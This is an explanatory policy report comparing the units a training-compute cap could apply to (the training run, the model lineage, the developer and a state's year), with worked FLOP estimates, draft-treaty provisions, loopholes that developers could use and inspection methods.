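# Units for a training-compute cap: the training run, the model lineage, the developer and the state's year

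## What is a training-compute cap, and what can it be attached to?

A training-compute cap is a limit on how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its behaviour. The operations, mostly multiplications and additions of decimal numbers, are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

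A cap of, say, 10²⁵ FLOP can't be applied until someone decides which operations count toward it: those of one training run, a model together with the earlier models it was developed from, a whole company, or a whole country over a year. This choice is the cap's unit, and the same work can be well under the cap with one unit and far over it with another.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and it is easily confused with a computer's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds* using the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Ten chips running for a week give the same total as one chip running for ten weeks.

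There are two usual ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, derive the six as follows. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, costs about twice as much, so the two together cost six. The other method starts from the hardware:

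training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, give enough detail about an Italian language model to try both formulas. EngGPT2 has 16 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, here about 3 billion parameters. Only those 3 billion count, because the rest do no arithmetic for that token. With 2.5 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) = 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. The second formula uses the main training phase's chip time, about 235,000 hours on A100s at 21% utilisation, and gives 235,000 hours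 × 3,600 seconds per hour × (312 × 10¹²) operations per second × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The two results differ by a little over a fifth, which is normal because the first formula leaves out some smaller operations and the inputs to both are rounded. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published the necessary figures. Wrong inputs cause larger errors than the choice of method. Putting all 16 billion parameters of EngGPT2 into the first formula would give 2.4 × 10²³, which is five times too high. Combining the known chip-hours with a guess of 50% utilisation, the figure in the worked examples of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), would give 1.3 × 10²³.

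The methods also require different evidence. A data-centre operator can confirm how many chips were used and how long they ran without seeing the model, but these figures don't show what the chips were doing. The parameter formula can assign operations to each stage of training, but it requires disclosing the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers often treat as secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation and would have developers report the results of both methods, since a large gap between them is a reason to look closer.

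### How a model comes about

Developers begin with experiments, in which they train small models, or large ones briefly, to choose a design, a data mix and settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Most of the weights from these experiments are never used in a product.

The model then goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. For EngGPT2, this phase took roughly 235,000 of about 250,000 chip-hours. Shorter phases on longer documents or better data often follow, and many of them are called mid-training.

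Post-training turns the result into something people can use. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good example answers, with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training adjusts its weights according to each answer's score. Post-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put around 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training.

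Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count, because the model must generate the answers it learns from. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for generating each token and six for training on it, for a total of eight. The method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also runs every answer through a reference model, which raises the total to ten. A rule that counted only the weight updates would record six in both cases.

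Many developers then use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the developers first make a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from a common base. They then train a single model on the outputs of all the experts. The final model depends on the experts' training, although users never run the experts themselves.

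Finally, the developer releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights, which is called open-weight release. Development rarely stops at release. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and training for an updated version usually resumes from one of them.

### One product, several totals

"The training compute of model X" has no single value, because there are several reasonable places to stop counting. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear breakdown of the compute used for Evon, a model for English and Indian languages from the company Gnani.AI. The last training stage, a reinforcement-learning run, took 763 chip-hours. Adding the earlier stages that Gnani.AI carried out and kept brings the total to about 53,000, some seventy times as much.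 That total excludes NVIDIA's pre-training of the base model that Gnani.AI started from. It also excludes tests, retries, discarded runs and side branches, including a trial on 120 billion tokens that helped Gnani.AI decide how much of each language to include.

Published compute totals also cover different parts of training. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), on a model that operates computers, reports 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of it for reinforcement learning, but excludes the base model's pre-training.

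Specialists disagree about which compute a regulator should count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison (usually around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model). They also argue that developers fine-tune so often that measuring it each time is impractical. The first argument is weaker now, given DeepSeek's 20%. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights. The European Commission asks developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

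### Why limit compute, and what makes a limit a cap

Regulators care about compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, though critics call it a poor proxy for risk. Models with more pre-training compute predict text better and tend to be more capable overall across many tasks, but compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task.

Its practical advantages are probably more important. A developer has to reserve chips and money well before a large run, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main pre-training run that it was going to cross a given compute threshold. Outsiders can also partly check compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*,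 point out that large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, and that a small number of firms dominate key steps in making those chips. Data and algorithms are harder to check because they are far easier to copy and hide.

Existing law uses compute mainly to set reporting thresholds, which trigger duties but, unlike caps, don't limit compute use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may also argue that its model is harmless despite its size. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting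 their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that fulfils the duties can still train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

A cap forbids using more than a set amount of training compute. Some proposals include caps, among them draft international treaties, and Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing one through physical limits on the connections between chips. Someone who supports compute thresholds does not necessarily support caps. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, but argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take.

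The accuracy of the count also matters more under a cap. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. With a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that error leads to a late notification, but with a cap at the same level, the developer has broken the law, and developer and regulator will argue about the method of estimation. Every choice about what to include also matters more for the same reason, so the unit should be defined more carefully for a cap than it has been in reporting rules.

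### The four units

Whatever the unit, someone has to keep a ledger, a running record of the compute charged to it.

A **training run** is one continuous process of updating a model's weights, from a stated starting point to a stated end. A cap on the training run counts only the compute used between those two points, and the count for the next run starts at zero. Evon's reinforcement-learning run would count as 763 chip-hours, no matter how much earlier work it built on. This unit requires a clear boundary between runs, and Erben and colleagues warn that continuous and multi-stage training is making that boundary increasingly ambiguous.

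A **lineage** is a model together with all the earlier models that the rule counts as its ancestors. Under a lineage cap, each model's balance passes to its descendants, so Evon's ledger would open with the compute NVIDIA had used for the base model. A model is clearly an ancestor if its weights are inherited. It is less clear whether a teacher model used in distillation should count. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, but the European Commission does not require developers to include the compute used to train the teacher.

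With the **developer** as the unit, the ledger covers all the training compute that a company uses during an accounting period such as a year, whichever models it goes into. The company is counted together with any affiliates, contractors and partners whose compute is treated as its own (the developer group). Gnani.AI's retries and abandoned branches would all count, while NVIDIA's pre-training would go in NVIDIA's ledger. A developer's total can therefore be larger than a lineage's because it includes discarded work, or smaller because it excludes other developers' pre-training.

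The widest unit is the **state's year**, which covers all the training compute used in a country over twelve months, after which the count starts again. The state would have to divide its allowance among its developers, and the rule would have to say whether compute belongs to the country where the chips are or the one where the company using them is based. Such a cap is close to a limit on the number of working chips. One A100 running at its peak all year performs about 10²² FLOP, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a year's work for about a thousand such chips, or nearly five thousand at EngGPT2's 21% utilisation. The number in a cap therefore means little without its unit, since a figure that is generous for one run could be very tight for a country.

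### Three tests

The units can be compared on three tests. The first is resistance to evasion. A unit resists evasion if little of the compute that made a model more capable can go uncounted while the developer follows the letter of the rule. Compute can go uncounted even when the developer has no intention of evading the cap. Gnani.AI built on NVIDIA's model because it was efficient and already capable, but a per-run count would still have missed NVIDIA's share of the compute.

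The second test is what data an inspector needs. Checking a single run requires either chip logs and a utilisation figure or the model's size and token count. Checking a lineage requires evidence of where the weights came from, which a company in another country may have to provide. For a developer's total, the difficult records are those of ownership and contracts. For a state's year, the inspector needs to know about every sizeable data centre in the country.

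The third test is how the unit works when a developer releases a model's weights openly. Gnani.AI has published Evon under a licence that allows anyone to modify it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further on chips that Gnani.AI neither controls nor knows about, and the result may be more capable than any model in Gnani.AI's own records. The rule therefore has to specify whether the earlier compute counts towards the new user's total, Gnani.AI's total or neither.

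## What does a cap on each training run cover, and what does it miss?

No country caps the compute of individual training runs, so such caps exist only in draft treaties. Two detailed drafts set the same limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, but apply it to different things.

### The two drafts

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. The ban would cover developing, deploying, transferring, possessing and using such systems, for civilian or military purposes. Governments would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti and Wasil expect the thresholds to fall as algorithms improve.

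The draft treaty's unit is the AI system, and its threshold refers to "the compute required to develop" it. The draft doesn't define a training run, and its articles use the term only once, in a passage on emergency plans that requires each government to show it can stop a run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. So a government would enforce the treaty by stopping runs, although the legal limit applies to the finished system. The draft also doesn't specify which computation belongs to a system, for example whether to count the computation used to train a base model from another company.

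Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do cap runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until someone knows how to build it safely. Their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these tiers:

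- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may carry out a run without declaring it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments must prohibit the run.
- If the run is post-training, the prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP.

The report on a planned run must include all the training code and data and an estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

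Another version of the agreement's *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but a weaker approval rule. The developer may go ahead if the inspecting body does not respond within 30 days, although the body can extend that period any number of times. An overworked inspecting body could therefore approve runs by default under this version, but would block them by default under the other.

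The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster, so a literal reading would leave most of the operations uncounted. Scher and colleagues count the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the count.

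### Why 10²⁴?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasoning behind these numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test its abilities.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The known relationships between compute and a model's prediction error hold only for fixed algorithms and data, and prediction error doesn't precisely determine a model's abilities. MIRI therefore chose a limit below the compute used to train the models of the time. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10²⁴. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

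The margin also allows for progress in algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. It imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. After two years at the threefold rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing. For the same reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a compute limit alone would not pause AI progress, even one below the amounts developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues pair their limit with restrictions on research into better algorithms.

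The 10²² threshold is based on the hardware individuals could own. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s (the NVIDIA data-centre chip that followed the A100) outside monitored facilities, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and reaching the upper one on unmonitored chips would be very slow. Higher limits would be easier to monitor, because a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this less weight.

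The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications. The limit is tight by current standards. If DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, that was roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times what the agreement would allow in one run.

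All of these reasons concern how capable a finished model might become. The figures for R1 and gpt-oss-120B are totals for whole models, and the tenfold or hundredfold differences between thresholds matter because more total compute tends to make a model more capable. But the agreement's prohibition applies to a training run, even though Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds in their notes as limits on the "total operations used to train an AI", and Finke also describes a limit on the compute for training an AI. The compute used in a run equals the model's total only if the developer trains the model from scratch in that single run.

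### When does a run begin and end?

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, provided the search updates the model's parameters.

Under the definition, any process that changes the weights through learning is a run, so a developer can't avoid it by calling its work "alignment" or "adaptation". The definition lists reinforcement learning, so the operations that generate the model's practice answers probably count too, although the text doesn't settle this. But the definition has no rule for where one process stops and the next begins. A search for good settings counts as one run, even though it may consist of hundreds of separate trainings.

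Checkpoints are the hardest case. When a chip fails during training, engineers load the last checkpoint and carry on. When a company updates a model six months after releasing it, engineers also load a checkpoint and carry on. The computation is the same, but most people would call the first a continuation and the second a new run. A legal definition has to separate them somehow, and each obvious way of doing so has a drawback:

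- **The software stops.** Every hardware failure would end a run and set the count back to zero.
- **The data or the training method changes.** Developers routinely change both between pre-training, mid-training and post-training, so one model would have several runs, each with a full allowance.
- **The developer releases the model.** Work on an unreleased model would count as one run however long it lasted, but each update after release would start from zero.
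- **The declaration ends.** A run would be whatever the developer had declared in advance, which is clear but lets the developer choose where to draw the line.

In practice the agreement comes closest to using the declaration. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must commit to the code, data and amount of compute it will use, and may then make only small changes that the technical body has approved beforehand. The agreement restricts resumption only when a government discovers a run above the limits. The government must halt that run, which can resume only with the technical body's approval. The agreement has no general rule on whether training from a checkpoint continues the old run or starts a new one.

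### Three runs and one model

Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and saves the weights. It then starts a second run of the same size from those weights, and a third from the weights the second run produces. Each run is under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the final model has received 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, almost twice the cap.

A thousand H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would finish each run in about seventeen and a half days, so the developer could complete all three in under two months.

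Whether the developer has broken the rules depends on the wording:

| Rule | Compute counted when the second run ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on each run | 6 × 10²³ | All three runs comply |
| Scher and colleagues, if the post-training limit applies to all models | 6 × 10²³, against a limit of 10²³ | The second run is illegal |
| Scher and colleagues, if it applies only to models older than the agreement | 6 × 10²³, against a limit of 10²⁴ | All three runs comply, if inspectors approve them |
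| Miotti and Wasil | Probably 1.2 × 10²⁴ | The system crosses the limit during the second run |
| A cap with a cumulative count, like that in the EU's AI Act | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | The model crosses the limit during the second run |

The agreement appears twice because its text and its notes support different readings. The text defines post-training as any run "executed after a model's pre-training", which would cover the second and third runs. The notes explain the lower limit as a measure for models that predate the agreement. A developer could also argue that its later runs are still pre-training, because they use general data and come before any specialised adaptation. But the agreement defines pre-training as the run that "initially" optimises the parameters, which suggests that a model has only one pre-training run.

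Even on the stricter reading, the agreement does not limit the combined compute of successive runs. A developer that started with 6 × 10²³ FLOP could add twelve post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP each and reach the same total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit only makes this slower and more conspicuous.

The inspectors are a better safeguard. Each of these runs is above 10²², so American and Chinese officials would see its code and could refuse permission. They would presumably notice if a developer returned with the same model for the twelfth time. But any refusal would be at their discretion, because the developer would have stayed within the numerical limits. Two governments that distrust each other may not want compliance to depend on an inspector's judgement.

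Some of the treaty precedents also limit each event separately. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. A per-event limit works for explosions because the yield of one test doesn't carry over into the next, whereas a training run can build on the training done in earlier runs.

Training with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three runs may achieve less than using the same amount in one. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so the best size grows with roughly the square root of compute. For three times the compute, a developer would want a model about 1.7 times as large. A developer that sized its model for the first run would use the later runs to train a model that was too small for the total compute. However, it could enlarge the model between runs, one of the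 techniques researchers have studied as gaps in compute rules.

### How much compute can go uncounted?

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tried to quantify several such gaps in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Their paper covers reporting thresholds, mainly the EU's and an American one of 10²⁶ FLOP that lapsed in January 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to a cap.

Pistillo and Villalobos begin with fine-tuning. Like Heim and Koessler, they think counting all of it would be impractical, so they would count it only when it exceeds 15% of the compute already used to train the model, either at once or in total. In the example of the three runs, the second is as large as the first, so it would count in full and take the model over the cap. A developer could add at most 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to a model already at 10²⁴ FLOP without having to count it.

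The 15% comes from a short calculation in a footnote. The data behind a well-known scaling law, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, suggest that prediction error varies by about 1% by chance. To be confident of a real improvement, Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2%. In the scaling law they use, error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so the required increase is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

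That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The calculation treats fine-tuning as additional pre-training and estimates when the improvement becomes statistically detectable, not when it becomes dangerous. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can improve a model much more with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The 15% threshold is a reasonable way to separate retraining from ordinary customisation, but there is little evidence that training below it is harmless.

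Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving from reusing models at up to tenfold, mainly from distilling a teacher model into a student. A per-run cap doesn't count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's run. They would either regulate any student whose teacher was above the threshold or make the threshold ten times lower for models built this way.

The tenfold figure has weak support. Some of the evidence comes from students that were about ten times smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than the language model BERT. The smaller size is a saving only if the student is as capable as its teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos largely assume that it is. More of the evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents, one of which matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In their own graph of language models, the best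 students reach equal performance with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. If that is closer to the true saving, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would be four times too strict.

The last figure is for expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, adds new parameters and continues training the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76% compared with training the large model from scratch. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an expansion run at the limit would therefore be equivalent to training from scratch with between 1.25 × 10²⁴ and about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But both ends of the range come from models such as BERT, GPT-2 and DeiT, an image-recognition model that supplied the 76%. All are far smaller than anything near a 10²⁴ cap, and the savings may not carry over.

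Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. There is much better evidence that the gaps exist than there is for their size. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, contained one of these gaps. It would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have heavily fine-tuned a model that started just below that level without the law ever covering it.

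A cap on each run can also miss work split across parallel runs. DeepSeek-V4's developers describe training specialist models and then a final model that learns from them all. Each of these models would have its own run and its own allowance. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give a financial example. DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, although DeepSeek used R1's outputs to improve V3. They would count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, including teacher models and discarded branches. They would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer so that they can't divide the work between them.

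A cap on each training run also misses the compute spent on answering users, as does every other limit on training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

### What would an inspector need?

To check a run, an inspector needs chip logs, a utilisation figure, the run's start and stop times and the number format the chips used. The developer's declaration should contain most of this. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that lists each activity and its purpose, shows how its compute figure was calculated, gives evidence for any estimates and explains any open resources it relied on. The explanation of open resources would often reveal that a run had started from existing weights.

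The inspector then has to check the declaration against records that the developer doesn't control. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments report the size and location of large concentrations of chips. These reports would help inspectors find the hardware but wouldn't show what it is used for. Scher and colleagues go further, proposing chip registers and on-site inspectors.

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies already hold useful records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these companies can see. For billing, they record which hardware a customer has reserved and for how long. For maintenance, they usually record power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some also record how busy each chip is. They don't normally look at the customer's code or data.

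Heim and colleagues call estimating a customer's operations from such records "compute accounting". The simplest version applies the hardware formula to the customer's bill, with an assumed utilisation. A more exact version uses measurements, such as the number of instructions executed, as recorded by counters on the chips.

Whether a run was legal can depend on whether it used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Suppose a bill shows 1,000 H100s for 18 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within a cap of 10²⁴. H100s perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so the same bill at the same utilisation could also mean 1.2 × 10²⁴ under the counting rule of Scher and colleagues, which would exceed the cap.

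The inspector must also separate training from other work, because customers use the same chips to run finished models. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could often recognise large training runs from the number of chips, their steady activity and the pattern of traffic between them. In one set of tests, software was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs. But the researchers generated most of the test data themselves on a few types of hardware, and none of the customers was trying to disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

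An inspector can rule out most customers without knowing what they were doing, by adding up the compute each one used with every provider. No single run can have used more than that total, so a customer whose total is below 10²⁴ FLOP can't have used rented chips to break a 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

The reasoning fails if the customer uses several cloud companies, or several accounts with one company. Each company would see only part of the training and might find nothing above the limit. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track the rate of computation as well as the total. Providers would then notice a customer using enough chips to complete a very large run within a few months, even if it left early. They also propose that providers share information in ways that protect customers' privacy. Both measures depend on knowing who the customer is. Heim and colleagues compare the problem to banking,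 where criminals split a large payment to stay below the amount that banks must report.

Some leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to a cloud company, so whoever keeps the records may have an interest in the result. For these cases, Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny, spot checks and protection for whistleblowers. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many small sites could also weaken compute caps, and recommends countermeasures.

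### The case for the run

Despite these gaps, the run has practical advantages as a unit. Developers plan large runs in advance and carry them out over weeks or months, so a regulator can learn of a run beforehand and stop it partway. Cloud companies can already cut off a customer's access, and Heim and colleagues suggest using that power to pause a run that exceeds its permitted compute. For people who fear that a sufficiently capable model might be impossible to contain, the purpose of a cap is to stop training before the model is complete.

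A regulator enforcing a cap on a lineage or a company would also do so by stopping whatever run was in progress, but it would first have to know how much of the allowance was left. Under a per-run cap, every run starts with the full allowance, so the inspector can begin counting on the first day without asking where the weights came from or what else the company has trained.

A university that downloads a model and trains it further can comply with a per-run cap using only its own records. This matters because, as Casper and colleagues point out, records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent. That is one of their reasons for leaving the compute behind open resources out of the count. Responsibility is also clear, because whoever operates the run can count its compute and stop it.

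For a model that a developer trains from scratch in one run, the cap also counts nearly all the compute that went into the weights. It becomes less accurate as developers reuse more earlier work. Fixing this requires some knowledge of that work, and how much depends on the rule. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule requires a figure for all the earlier training, which is already a step towards adding up the compute of a model's ancestors. The stricter reading of the agreement, which sets a lower cap for every run that starts from existing weights, requires only knowing whether a run did so. An inspector who can see the code and the first checkpoint should be able to tell.

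## How can a model's ancestry be defined so that its compute adds up?

A cap on the lineage applies to the total compute of all the training runs behind a model. This total is easy to calculate when the runs form a single chain. It is harder when a model has two parents that share a parent of their own, or when a model has learned from another without inheriting its weights.

### Adding up a family tree

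A directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, can represent a model's history. Each point stands for one stage of training and carries the compute of that stage alone. An arrow runs from an earlier stage to a later one if the later stage used something from it that the rule recognises, such as weights or outputs. The arrows can't form a loop, because training can only draw on models that already exist. (When two models train each other, the rule has to treat them as a single point or break their training into short successive stages.)

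A model's ancestors are all the points from which a path of arrows leads to it. The counting rule is:

total compute of a model = its own compute + the own compute of every distinct ancestor

In symbols, T(m) = c(m) + Σ c(a), where a runs over the set of m's ancestors. A set contains each member only once, so an ancestor adds its compute once, however many paths lead from it to m.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It then makes two specialised versions, one for programming and one for medicine, using a further 1 × 10²³ FLOP for each. Finally, it merges the two versions by combining their weights into one set, for example by averaging them. The merger and a little training afterwards take 0.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

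If each model inherits its parents' totals, the merged model's total includes the base model twice, once through each specialised version. Each specialised version has a total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the merged model gets (6 + 6 + 0.2) × 10²³ = 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every ancestor once gives (5 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) × 10²³ = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the merged model is illegal by the first sum but has more than a quarter of its allowance left by the second.

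The chips performed the base model's operations only once, so 7.2 × 10²³ is the accurate figure. Summing along paths also overcounts more with every generation. If the developer splits the merged model into two new versions and merges those, the base model counts four times, and after ten rounds in all it counts 1,024 times. The same problem affects ordinary practice, because developers often average several checkpoints from one training run, which tends to work better than using the last checkpoint alone. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the path method would count 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5 times the compute of the run. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute added between one checkpoint and the next, so the total would equal the compute of a single run.

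Counting each ancestor once requires more than a compute total for each model. If each parent has a total of 6 × 10²³, the merged model's total could be anywhere between about 6.2 × 10²³ and 12.2 × 10²³, depending on how much history the parents share. The ledger therefore has to list each ancestor with an identifier and a compute figure, and a merged model's list combines its parents' lists without duplicates. The entries should be stages of training, not finished models. If the medical version had branched off when the base model was four-fifths trained, only 4 × 10²³ of the base model's compute would belong to the medical version's ancestry.

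Lineage totals can't be added together, either. The four models in the example have totals of 5, 6, 6 and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. These sum to 2.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the developer used only 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP altogether.

A correct total isn't necessarily a good measure of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for requirements that rest on cumulative compute. The total is a particularly weak measure for merged models because, as Erben and colleagues note, combining models brings diminishing returns for the compute that went into them.

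*MeMo* (2026) compared two ways to train a model to memorise material that arrived in two equal batches. One was to train on each batch separately and merge the results, and the other was to retrain on both batches together once the second arrived. Merging took a third less compute overall, because retraining meant discarding the first version, but the retrained model was more accurate. If the discarded version were left out, both final models would have the same lineage total, so the total would not show which was more accurate.

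### How far back should the count go?

The formula is the easy part. The total depends much more on which arrows the rule recognises, and proposals differ enormously on this.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple gives the widest definition in *Compute Thresholds* (2023). Dalrymple proposed a "Frontier" threshold, above which inspectors would have to oversee a training run, and a higher "Horizon" threshold, above which the run would be forbidden by default. Both apply to the size of the "compute graph", which includes all computations in the run's causal history back to before September 2021. The graph covers base models, models that may have generated some of the training data, and everything that went into those models.

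Dalrymple's definition exempts a developer from tracing any history only if every input to the run is either random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021. A model trained from scratch on a web archive that provably predates that month would therefore start with no inherited compute.

Dalrymple also weights operations by number format. A multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic counts as 1.0 "standard FLOP", one in 16-bit as 1.2 and one in a common 4-bit format as 0.7, although Dalrymple calls these figures negotiable. A lineage needs some such convention because its older models may have been trained in a different format from its newer ones. If the base model in the merger example used 16-bit arithmetic and everything later used 8-bit, Dalrymple's weights would raise the total from 7.2 × 10²³ to 8.2 × 10²³. Erben and colleagues and the European Commission count all operations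 equally.

Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and wants governments to prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines a "compute causal graph". The graph for an AI output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. The graph extends back through any AI-generated inputs and stops "where a human has provided a significant change to the input".

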